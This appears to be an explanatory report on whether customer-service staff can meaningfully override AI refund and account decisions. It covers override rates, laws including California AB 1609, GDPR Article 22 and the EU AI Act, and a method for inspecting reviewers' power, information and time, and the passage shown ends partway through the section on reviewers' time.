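# Meaningful human override of AI decisions in customer service: testing whether staff can intervene, and reading override rates

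## What it means to override an automated customer service decision

Companies increasingly let AI systems decide routine customer service matters, such as whether a customer gets a refund, keeps an account or receives compensation for a late parcel. The system reads the customer's message and the order record, compares them with company policy and issues a decision. In December 2026, the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, had added such tools to the product it sells to customer service departments.

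Automated customer service systems make mistakes, so companies usually say that a person can step in and change the outcome. Sometimes that is true, but in other cases a person is there, and may even have an "override" button, yet wrong refusals go out about as often as they would without anyone there. Telling these cases apart requires precise terms, because staff do many things to AI decisions that look like changing them but don't change the outcome for the customer.

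### A running example

An invented online retailer uses an AI system to decide 10,000 refund claims a week. The system approves 8,000, and the retailer pays these without human review. The system proposes to refuse the other 2,000. Reviewers are staff who check AI decisions before or after they reach the customer, and this retailer has 8 who check the proposed refusals before customers receive them. Each reviewer gets 250 a week, or 50 a day over a five-day week.

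In this example, 5% of the proposed refusals, 100 a week, are wrong under the company's own policy and the law, and the other 1,900 are correct. One of the wrong refusals might concern a kettle that arrived cracked. The policy allows claims within 30 days of delivery, but the system counted from dispatch and proposed refusing the claim as two days late. If the errors are spread evenly, each reviewer sees two or three wrong refusals a day among 47 or 48 correct ones. A real company would not know at the start which refusals were wrong, or how many. The example fixes the number to show what a given measurement would detect and what it would miss.

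### What counts as an override

A person overrides an AI system when they replace or reverse a decision it made or proposed, and their own decision takes effect. For example, a reviewer changes the decision on a customer's kettle claim from "refuse" to "refund", and the customer gets the money.

Regulators often use the broader word "intervention". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its self-assessment tool, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026), includes overriding, suspending or disregarding an automated output as forms of intervention. A reviewer who puts the kettle refusal on hold to ask a colleague about the 30 days has therefore intervened, but the refusal is overridden only if the refund later goes out.

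The words "takes effect" exclude many apparent reversals. *Help! Amazon said "yes" to a $179 refund—and then it said "no"* (Elliott, 2026) describes a customer who wanted to return a pair of running shoes after an ankle injury. Amazon support gave conflicting advice over several chats, then a member of staff confirmed by email that the $179 would arrive within 48 hours. It did not, and Amazon's executive customer relations office later refused the refund because the return window had closed and the shoes came from a third-party seller. Amazon paid, and added a $50 credit, only after Elliott, a consumer advocate, took up the case. Elliott does not say whether AI had any part in the earlier answers. If it did, a log of staff actions would still show a reversal on the day of the email, weeks before the customer had any money. The same words exclude a case in which staff reopen an account and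 fraud software closes it again overnight.

Escalation differs from an override because it only passes a customer or case from the AI system to a person, who may or may not have the power to change the outcome. A company that reports these transfers as overrides is therefore miscounting. The transfer itself can also fail. In Elliott's *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (2026), a woman asks PayPal's chatbot for help after hackers empty her account of $125. The chatbot offers to connect her to a person, she types "Yes", and the chatbot repeats the offer. This happens four times. Even if the transfer had worked, the person she reached might not have been able to help. Elliott points to a Colorado law, due to take effect in January 2027, that gives people a right to review by a trained person who can overturn the decision.

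When the AI system also writes the reply, editing is easy to confuse with overriding. An edit is an override only if it changes the decision. A reviewer who softens the opening line of the kettle refusal, corrects the customer's name and adds an apology has not overridden it, because the customer is still refused a refund. If the reviewer edits the letter to grant the refund, and the customer receives it, that is an override. The company needs to set a rule in advance for intermediate cases. A sensible rule would count half a refund in place of none, because the decision has changed, but not a goodwill voucher sent with an unchanged refusal.

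Switching off the whole system is a bigger step than overriding a single decision. In the checklist, the EDPS treats it as a separate power, a "stop-the-line" authority that lets operators pause or halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, makes a similar distinction. Real-time oversight acts on single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, while systemic oversight recalibrates, retrains or redesigns the system. A reviewer at the retailer who notices that the system always counts from dispatch can correct the decision on the kettle claim, but the system will make the same mistake on the next such claim. Pausing the system prevents new mistakes, but past refusals remain in force until somebody reverses them one by one.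 A company therefore needs both powers, and showing that it has one doesn't show that it has the other.

### Two routes to a person

A person can review an AI decision before the customer hears of it or after the customer objects to it. In draft guidance from March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls review before the decision "human involvement" and review at the customer's request "human intervention". These terms belong to law about decisions with serious effects on people, but the difference in timing matters for any refund decision.

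In a review before the decision, the retailer's AI system proposes to refuse the kettle claim as late, and the proposal joins a queue. A reviewer opens the case and sees the proposal, the stated reason and, on a well-designed screen, the claim itself with its photograph and delivery record. The reviewer compares the reason with the evidence, then approves the refusal or replaces it with a refund. The customer gets an answer only after this review. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which covers automated decision-making (ADM), the person must be involved before the company applies the decision, while it can still be changed, and should have the discretion and authority to change it.

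Review after an objection begins once the company has told the customer that it refused the claim, on what grounds and how to challenge it. The customer writes back, perhaps with a courier's receipt that shows the delivery date. The case then has to go to a person who reopens the decision instead of explaining it again. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ICO, 2026) says that the reviewer should have all the data and original facts that the system used, and should weigh any new evidence from the customer. If the reviewer finds for the customer, the company still has to issue the refund. Some companies offer only this route. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and where nobody looks at the individual case unless the customer challenges the decision.

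Each route can catch problems that the other misses. A check in advance protects customers who would never complain, but the reviewer sees mainly the file that the AI system used and won't learn of facts missing from it. An objection can bring in those facts, but it may come too late to undo all the harm, which matters more for a frozen bank account, another of the ICO's examples, than for a kettle. Objections also come only from people with the time and confidence to object, so the overturn rate (the share of contested decisions that the company reverses on complaint or appeal) describes an unusual group of cases and is not the error rate for all customers. The retailer can use both routes, in which case a refusal that one reviewer approved may return as a complaint, ideally to a different reviewer.

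The ICO does not count spot checks as human involvement, because some decisions go out unchecked, or as human intervention, because the customer does not initiate them. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that people who sample past decisions find errors only after the harm is done, and that customers outside the sample get no help. Sampling is still useful for measuring how well a system and its reviewers perform, which is a separate task from correcting one customer's case.

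### Formal and effective override

Suppose two companies publish the same policy: "A member of our team can review and change any automated refusal." At the first, staff who take a customer's call can open the claim, look at the photograph and issue the refund immediately. At the second, staff see only the refusal and a paragraph of wording. They have no permission to issue refunds and no one to pass the case to, so they read the refusal out and end the call. An auditor who read only the policy could not tell which company's staff can change a refusal.

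Both companies have formal override, meaning that the rules or the software allow a person to change the decision, whether or not anyone does or can in practice. Override is effective when people notice wrong decisions, have the power, information and time to change them, do change them, and the changes hold. The second company's staff lack the power to change decisions, which is enough to make its override ineffective. The first company's staff have that power, but whether the other conditions are met is unknown. They may have only 40 seconds per case, or a manager who disapproves of refunds, or they may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when available evidence shows that it is wrong.

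Client advisers in Poland's public employment offices had the authority to override an algorithm's decisions but faced obstacles to using it. According to the EDPS, between 2014 and 2019 the algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. The advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override its classification. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The case involves a welfare service and an older kind of software, but none of these obstacles is specific to either, and a refund team could face any of them.

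The EDPS draws on earlier research to set out four conditions for oversight to work. People must have a means to intervene, the information to judge the system's decisions, agency (in practice, the freedom to disagree with the system when they should), and intentions that fit the job. Staff at the second company lack the means to intervene. The Polish advisers nominally had the means, but many lacked the freedom to disagree. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a post by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining the person's authority, competence and diligence. Checking diligence can identify reviewers who could change a decision but do not look at it, a problem that changing permissions will not fix. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can create an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable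 to prevent it. For a customer, that may be worse than an openly automated process, because everyone involved believes that somebody has checked the decision.

### Four rates

Effective override depends partly on numbers, and four of them recur.

- The **override rate**, *r*, is the share of reviewed AI decisions that people change. At the retailer, it is the share of the 2,000 proposed refusals that reviewers turn into refunds.
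- The **system error rate**, *e*, is the share of reviewed AI decisions that are wrong by the company's own policy and the law. Here it is 5%, by assumption. It covers the refusals only, since nobody reviews the 8,000 approvals.
- The **catch rate**, *s*, is the share of wrong AI decisions that reviewers change, so at the retailer it concerns the 100 wrong refusals.
- The **false override rate**, *f*, is the share of correct AI decisions that reviewers change, and it concerns the other 1,900.

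The catch rate comes closest to what people mean when they ask whether override works, but the override rate is the one companies have. The retailer can calculate *r* by counting entries in its log, while the other three require someone to establish which refusals were wrong. *r* rises both when a reviewer correctly reverses the refusal of the kettle claim and when a reviewer pays someone who has no valid claim. Amazon said the refund for the running shoes did not comply with policy, so if an AI system had refused it, staff who reversed the refusal would have raised the false override rate and left the catch rate unchanged. How much we can infer about the other three rates from *r* depends on the formula that links all four.

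### Who needs to know

A customer who is wrongly refused a refund has to decide whether to spend an evening contesting the decision. Doing so is close to pointless unless the employee who handles the complaint can issue the refund instead of just repeating the refusal. The customer can't tell beforehand, because companies promise human review whether or not their staff have that power.

The retailer pays eight people to catch about 100 errors a week, and it may accept a weaker AI system because it believes they catch them. The EDPS warns that organisations may skimp on testing a system because they assume human checks will find its defects. A quick look at the log will not show whether the retailer's belief is correct. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the EDPS checklist, a process with almost no overrides may have an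 excellent system or staff who rely on it too much.

Regulators care because many legal protections depend on whether a person really took part in a decision, and a person who approves everything unread can make an automated process look like a human one. In a draft impact assessment of May 2026, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for its automated decisions and partly for telling drivers too little about them. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts fully automatically over suspected fraud or low customer reviews, which cut off their income from the platform. Uber has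 appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

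## What the law requires of the person who steps in

Some laws contain access rules, which require a company to let a customer reach a member of staff, often within a set time. Others contain authority rules, which require that the person who reviews a decision be able to change it. Staff who can only read out a refusal can satisfy an access rule but not an authority rule.

Rules that give customers access to a person mostly cover everyday customer service, including refunds, while rules that require that person to have authority mostly cover decisions with serious effects, such as refusing a loan or cutting off someone's income. Under these rules, the customer with the cracked kettle may therefore have a right to talk to somebody, but not necessarily to somebody who can issue the refund. Consumer law may well entitle the customer to the money, but that entitlement does not oblige the company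 to connect them to someone who can pay it.

### California's AB 1609

The governor of California signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), requires these businesses to offer a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where they provide customer service, at least during regular business hours. Commonly understood commands are enough, so a customer can make the request by typing "speak to a person" to a chatbot.

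The company must then try either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to give a specific time, within one business day, when a person will call or connect. Pharmacies may instead return a phone call within one business hour. After the connection, the company must try to keep any single wait to 15 minutes and all waiting, including time in escalation queues, to an hour. If the kettle's owner asks for a person at 10:00 on a Tuesday, a connection at 10:14 complies, and so does an appointment at 9:30 on Wednesday. The 15-minute limit does not cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. A company also does not have to open a new channel, such as a telephone line, that it did not offer on 1 January 2027.

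The act defines a "customer service agent" as a natural person who works for or represents the business and directly provides customer service or support. Neither this definition nor any other provision requires the agent to have training, access to the customer's file or the power to change a decision. A contractor who can see only the refusal and a paragraph of approved wording satisfies the act by responding within 15 minutes.

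Business groups noticed the ambiguity before the bill passed. In *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a June letter sent on behalf of insurers, banks, technology companies and others, the California Chamber of Commerce asked legislators whether any live representative would stop the 15-minute clock, or only one with the skills to deal with the problem, such as a fraud specialist. The legislature granted other requests in the letter, including the use of the account address to decide who is a Californian customer. It did not answer the question about representatives directly, and the definition it passed fits any live representative.

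The bill's author, Assembly member Rick Chavez Zbur, had described a more ambitious aim. In a statement printed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), he said that customers who ask for help deserve to reach a person who can understand the problem and help fix it. A prosecutor could cite that statement, but would be asking a court to read into the definition a condition the legislature left out.

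The time limits are also not strict, because a company need only make a "good faith effort" to meet them. It makes that effort if it uses commercially reasonable and practicable standards that it designed and intended for compliance. If a company had staffed sensibly for normal demand, one customer's 40-minute wait would not by itself prove a violation. Information technology outages and other emergencies also excuse missed limits.

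Only a public prosecutor can sue. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. The Chamber had asked legislators to rule out counting violations by customer or by call, but the final text does not settle whether that is allowed. A single $5,000 penalty would be trivial to a company of this size, but counting by call could bring penalties of up to $10,000 for each of several thousand calls.

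### Objections to AB 1609, and the replies

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that strict time limits push staff to put speed ahead of care and make it harder to prioritize urgent cases such as fraud. If so, the act could weaken override, because a hurried employee is less likely to open the file and notice that the system counted from the wrong date. The legislature responded by loosening the limits. The March version of the bill allowed five minutes to reach a person and ten minutes of waiting in total, according to the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). The final act allows 15 minutes and an hour, with appointments as an alternative.

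It also limits only waiting time, so staff may spend as long as they like on a case once they have picked it up. That answers only part of the objection, because a company that does not hire more people or book more appointments can shorten its queues only by shortening its calls.

InternetWorks, an industry group that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, objected that a free app and an online marketplace would face identical rules, that the bill assumed telephone support was best, and that offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger costly duties towards all of them. The first two objections have little force against the final text, which excludes free services and does not require anyone to start a telephone line. The third has lost its force because the final act applies to large businesses whether or not they use a chatbot, a change the Chamber had criticised as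 a vast expansion of the bill.

The Reason Foundation, a think tank, argued that violations would be hard to prove because the March version did not require companies to log response times, which would have left the attorney general to build a case from consumer complaints. The final act does not require logs either, although a company that wants to rely on the good faith standard has a strong reason to keep them. The foundation proposed testing instead whether customers can get their problems resolved, by a person or a machine. That test is closer to what the kettle's owner needs than a deadline for answering the phone, but someone would have to decide when a problem counts as resolved, and a company might well count a problem it has firmly refused to fix as resolved.

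The bill's supporters relied mainly on evidence that customers dislike chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a white paper by the polling company Ipsos in which 85% of respondents said they usually need a human to solve their problem, and 35% said chatbots solve problems effectively. These figures show that customers want to reach a person, but not how often that person can fix the problem. The bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, also said openly that it wanted to protect its members' jobs.

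Software companies are already adapting. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the transfer to a person into their AI products. It also reports that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, which removes one small reason to keep customers with the chatbot. But these changes only affect escalation, and a company could perfect that without giving its staff any power over refunds.

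### Access rules in Europe

Under EU Directive 2023/2673, consumers buying financial services at a distance, for example through a website or an app, can ask for and obtain human intervention when they deal with a trader's online tools, such as a chatbot or an automated adviser. They have this right before signing the contract, but afterwards only "in justified cases". The person who intervenes must use the same language as the information the trader gave before the contract. National laws had to apply these rules from 19 June 2026.

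The directive's right to human intervention is weaker than the one in EU data protection law, where the phrase means review by someone who can change a decision. The directive includes the right in an article on adequate explanations, whose purpose is to help consumers judge whether a product suits them. An employee who clearly explains why the bank's system offers only the expensive version of a loan has done what the directive requires.

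Spain has gone further for ordinary customer service. Its Law 10/2025, which parliament passed in December 2025, gives companies until late December 2026 to adapt. It covers large companies in general, as well as providers of basic services such as energy and water. They may not use answering machines or similar automated tools as the only means of customer service, and a customer who phones can ask for a person. Companies should answer 95% of such calls in under three minutes on average, and they must resolve complaints within 15 working days. The complaint deadline helps customers more than the limit on waiting time, but neither determines whether the person who answers has the authority to grant a customer's request.

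### GDPR Article 22 and "fabricating human involvement"

The most influential rule on the authority of the person who steps in is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's data protection authorities read this as a general ban on such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their side and contest the decision.

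Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a company cannot avoid it by hiring someone to click "approve" all day. As the AEPD recounts, the authorities' guidelines rule out "fabricating human involvement". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the authorities' joint body, has adopted these guidelines. If an employee routinely applies automated profiles to people without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) treats a solely automated decision as one that lacks meaningful human intervention.

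The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank then decided whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Having an employee act on the score therefore does not change its legal status if the score determines the outcome in practice.

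Whether Article 22 covers a refused refund is less clear. The guidelines count an effect on someone's contractual rights as a legal effect, and a customer who is owed a refund has such a right. But they also state that only serious effects qualify, so refusing a refund for a kettle probably would not. Decisions to cancel a contract or refuse credit are much more likely to qualify. A customer service department that handles both kinds of decision may be legally required to give its reviewers authority in some cases and free to choose whether to do so in others.

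### What Uber and Ola could not show

In two rulings in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test to companies that had staff in the process. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had asked for their data and for an explanation of automated decisions about them. The companies owed that explanation only if the decisions were automated in the sense of Article 22, so the court had to examine what the staff had done.

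Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that software flagged suspicious activity, employees in a specialised risk team investigated, and two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Among other things, Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had.

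The Ola case concerned money as well as access to work. Ola's systems deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips the systems classed as invalid, and scored drivers on their probability of fraud. Ola argued that Article 22 did not cover either practice. The court treated both as automated decision-making and ordered the company to explain them.

Uber's process, as described, was stronger than that of many refund departments, where a single reviewer can approve a refusal alone. It failed because Uber described a formal power to override the system but did not prove to the court that this power was effective. Records of flagged drivers whom the risk team had investigated and cleared would have been an obvious way to prove it. The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber in a case that also concerned deactivations, so failing to prove human involvement can have consequences well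 beyond having to write an explanation.

### The UK's reformed rules

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) dates the change to 5 February 2026. The regulator says the law has moved from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, 2026). Companies may now generally let a system decide alone, with restrictions for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, hear their side, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome.

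The reform also wrote the test for human involvement into the statute. A decision is solely automated if it involved no meaningful human involvement. *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that human review therefore has two legal roles. It determines whether a decision is solely automated, and a company must provide it if the decision is.

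A company that claims its staff are meaningfully involved is therefore also claiming that it is exempt from the safeguards. If staff are not meaningfully involved and the decision is significant, the company owes its customers notices and reviews that it has probably never set up.

The ICO expects the staff member to have authority over a decision that can still change, to take into account the data behind it, and to have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. This applies to every decision about a person, and the company should record how the staff member took part. The ICO sets similar standards for anyone who reviews a solely automated decision on request. The company must act on the request within one month, which it can extend by two more if the case is complex. The customer may therefore wait weeks under the UK rules for someone who can change the decision,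 whereas AB 1609 provides a person within minutes who may have no power to do so.

The regulator's clearest example of how human involvement fails comes from recruitment. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it dealt with believed their software only supported managers' decisions, but the evidence often suggested otherwise. In one case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. A manager trained to review every candidate studies the greens but only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button. The same process can therefore produce both solely automated decisions and decisions with meaningful human involvement. The retailer's reviewers could likewise examine expensive claims carefully and approve cheap ones with little scrutiny, in which case only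 the decisions on expensive claims would have had meaningful human involvement.

Under the ICO guidance, a system that only applies a simple rule that a person has set is not making a decision of its own. The ICO's example is a business that chooses which payment cards it accepts and has software reject the rest. A retailer whose software only counted days against a fixed limit might use the same argument. The argument would not work for a system that assesses whether a claim is credible from the customer's message and purchase history.

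Second, similar decisions can be significant for some people and not for others. A company that cannot confidently tell these people apart should apply the safeguards to everyone. Being refused a £40 refund is a nuisance to most customers, but for a few it may mean losing a week's food money, so a cautious company would consider this before excluding all refunds from the safeguards.

None of this guidance is final. The ICO (2026) published the draft on 31 March 2026, closed the consultation on 29 May, and gives "Winter 2026" as the date for the finished version. In a report of 13 November, the ICO (2026) still described its code of practice on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A new body, the Information Commission, had already taken over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

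Ministers could also change the test without a new act of parliament, because *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the 2025 Act lets them make regulations declaring whether human involvement in a given type of case counts as meaningful. A company designing its review process now should base it on the statute and treat the draft as the best available indication of how the regulator will interpret the law.

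### California's privacy regulations

California also has an authority rule, and companies already using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply with it by 1 January 2027, the day on which AB 1609 takes effect. The rule forms part of the regulations of the state's privacy agency. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Human involvement has three parts. The person must:

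- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision,
- review and analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A reviewer who can issue refunds but never opens the file fails the second part of the definition. A reviewer who studies the file but must ask a manager for permission may fail the third, unless the manager also does the analysis. The definition is useful outside California too, because each part can be checked separately.

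The regulations, however, apply only to significant decisions about financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They cover a bank that lets software refuse someone a current account, but not a retailer that refuses to refund a kettle. A business within their scope must normally let people opt out of the automated decision, unless it lets them appeal to a person with the knowledge and authority to change the outcome. Companies therefore have an incentive to give their reviewers the power to overturn decisions.

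From January, Californians will have a right to reach a person if their refund claim fails, and may have a right to reach someone who can reverse the decision if their loan application fails.

### The EU AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit reference to override. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The split is sensible, because staff can override a decision only if the system allows it and their employer has given them the authority.

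These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists as high-risk. The list includes assessing creditworthiness, pricing life or health insurance and managing workers, but not ordinary customer service. The credit entry makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so a bank cannot assume that the act covers a system that freezes accounts on suspicion. Most customer service chatbots fall only under a separate transparency article, which requires that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, but does not give them a right to deal with a person.

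The Platform Work Directive protects people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including to override automated decisions. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker can ask for a written explanation and a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks.

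The directive also bars platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise mistreating staff for carrying out their oversight duties. The other rules in this section require reviewers to have authority but give no specific protection to those who use it. An adviser in the Polish employment offices whose manager frowned on overrides would gain more from protection against reprisals than from another rule granting authority. The directive does not protect customer service staff who review refunds, but a company could easily copy the clause into its own policy.

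### What a company must be able to show

The evidence that a company complies with an access rule comes largely from its telephone or chat system, which records when a customer asked for a person and when one answered. For an authority rule, the company needs evidence of what its staff may change, what they know, what they looked at and whether they influenced the result. The last column of the table lists what a company would need if a regulator, prosecutor or court challenged it. The law expressly requires some of these records, while others, such as the response times under AB 1609, are the practical way to prove compliance.

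| Rule | Who is covered | Access or authority | Evidence the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1609 | Californian customers of businesses with more than $500 million in revenue, with exemptions such as free services | Access | Times of requests, connections and holds; appointments offered; staffing standards that show a good faith effort |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Consumers who buy financial services at a distance | Access | A working route from online tools to a person who speaks the right language |
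| Spain's Law 10/2025 | Customers of large companies and of basic service providers | Access | Call-answering times; dates on which complaints arrived and were resolved |
| GDPR Article 22 | People facing solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Authority | Reviewers' power and competence; the data they considered; signs that they influence results |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | People in the same position under UK law | Authority | A record of how a person took part in each decision or, if none did, the notices and reviews that customers received |
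| California privacy regulations | Consumers facing significant decisions on finance, housing, education, work or healthcare | Authority | Reviewers who can interpret the output, who analysed it with other relevant information, and who could change the decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People affected by high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 for listed uses | Authority | A design that permits override; the training, authority and support of the people assigned to oversight |
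| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms | Authority, with protection for reviewers | Enough trained staff with power to override; human decisions on suspensions; written reasons; no reprisals against reviewers |

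## Checking whether staff are able to intervene

A company can collect much of the evidence listed above by inspecting its own review process. The inspection covers power, effect, information, time, knowledge and consequences, in that order, because timing reviewers is of little use if they cannot issue a refund. It shows whether a reviewer could notice and reverse a wrong refusal, but the company needs other tests to find out whether reviewers actually do so.

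### Four conditions for effective oversight

The four conditions for oversight that the EDPS uses come from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to reduce it:

- **Causal power**: the person can make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world, such as whether a customer gets a refund.
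- **Epistemic access**: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help.
- **Self-control**: the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- **Fitting intentions**: the person wants to do what the role requires.

On this definition, oversight is effective if and only if the person meets all four conditions.

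The power and effect steps of the inspection test causal power. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence a system, such as a broken stop button. A company may not discover one until it traces a reversed decision to its final outcome. The information, knowledge and time steps test epistemic access. Time is included because a reviewer with only a few seconds cannot learn enough about a case. The consequences step mainly concerns intentions. No step tests self-control separately. People can lose it when they are exhausted or when their work is so dull that their attention wanders, so the inspector should note shift lengths and breaks while measuring time.

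The EDPS replaces self-control with agency, so it treats fear of a manager's reaction as a lack of agency. Sterz and colleagues discuss a similar fear, of having to justify an override in a report, as a threat to fitting intentions. Which category the fear is put in matters little, as long as somebody checks for it.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If so, a retailer cannot fairly blame reviewers for missing errors that it gave them no time or information to find. People in this position may also feel less involved. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured feelings, not error rates, but it is a reason to check what staff can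 do before asking them how well they understand the system.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open in their definition how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because that depends on the setting. A company therefore has to set its own thresholds, preferably before it sees the results.

### Power

The inspector sits with a front-line employee, uses that employee's ordinary login to open a claim the system has refused, and tries to change the refusal to a refund. This can be a test claim, such as one for a £40 kettle. A demonstration from an administrator's account is weak evidence that front-line staff can intervene, because administrators usually have wider permissions.

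The inspector should record the largest refund the employee can issue, who must approve a larger one, how long approval takes and which decisions nobody on the team can change. The inspector should also repeat the attempt with a contractor and with someone on a night shift, when the manager who approves refunds may be unavailable.

The company can judge the effect of these limits only by comparing them with its actual cases. Suppose the retailer's reviewers can refund up to £50, and 600 of the 2,000 weekly refusals concern larger sums. The reviewers then cannot overturn 30% of the refusals unless the approval route works. To test the route, the inspector can submit a larger claim and see whether a manager opens the file and answers.

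The retailer passes if the employee can issue the refund in the same session, or if a named person with the authority does so within a set time, such as one working day. It may fail because the refund button is greyed out or because the request sits in a queue that nobody processes. The screen can also offer too few choices. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) warns in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide it published for consultation, that software may limit staff to a yes-or-no choice where they would previously have found a tailored solution. For example, a reviewer who can only refund the full price or refuse cannot send the customer a replacement lid.

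### Effect

After reversing the test refusal, the inspector checks every system that could undo the reversal. Billing should release the £40, and the payment should arrive. The customer should get a message that matches the new decision, with no automated refusal a day later. The fraud software should stop counting the claim as rejected, because otherwise the customer's next claim is more likely to be refused. If the AI system reassesses open claims overnight, the inspector should check again in the morning.

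A test environment may not connect to the bank or the fraud software, so the retailer needs to run at least a few of these tests with real payments. The reversal passes if it is still in place after a full billing cycle and after each automated process that handles the claim has run. For a reopened account, the inspector should also check that the customer can log in the next day and use the linked services.

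A few test claims will not reveal occasional failures, so the retailer can also check whether customers received the money in a random sample of real reversals from the previous quarter. If 27 of 30 did, one in ten of the sampled reversals failed. Even if all 30 did, the true failure rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Information

The inspector sits beside a reviewer and opens ten refusals from the queue. For each, the reviewer tries to find what the customer wrote, any photograph, the order and delivery records, and the policy clause the system applied. The retailer passes this step if the reviewer could reach a decision from this material without seeing the AI system's proposal.

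In the cracked kettle case, the reviewer needs the dispatch date, the delivery date and the date of the claim, as well as the system's conclusion. If the screen reads only "refused: claim made 32 days after the start of the return period", the reviewer can't tell that the system counted from dispatch. Adding a fluent paragraph about the 30-day rule wouldn't reveal this either, and would make the explanation look even more complete.

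Some relevant facts will not be in the file. The Dutch authority gives the example of an address field left empty because the person has a protected address, which an algorithm might misread. It suggests asking whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, whether they can get it if not, and whether they can correct the data. At the retailer, this means checking that a reviewer can ask the customer for a courier's receipt, attach it to the claim and base the decision on it.

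Showing reviewers more data does not always help, since they can miss the delivery date among 200 fields. To protect privacy, the EDPS also recommends in its checklist that organisations mask sensitive data reviewers do not strictly need. The inspector should confirm that the mask does not hide the evidence. Common signs of failure are that reviewers keep a second program open to look up deliveries, or say they approve a refusal when they cannot see why the system proposed it.

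### Time

The retailer's eight reviewers each spend 10 hours a week on refusals and other work for the rest of the week. Together they have 80 hours, or 4,800 minutes, for 2,000 refusals:

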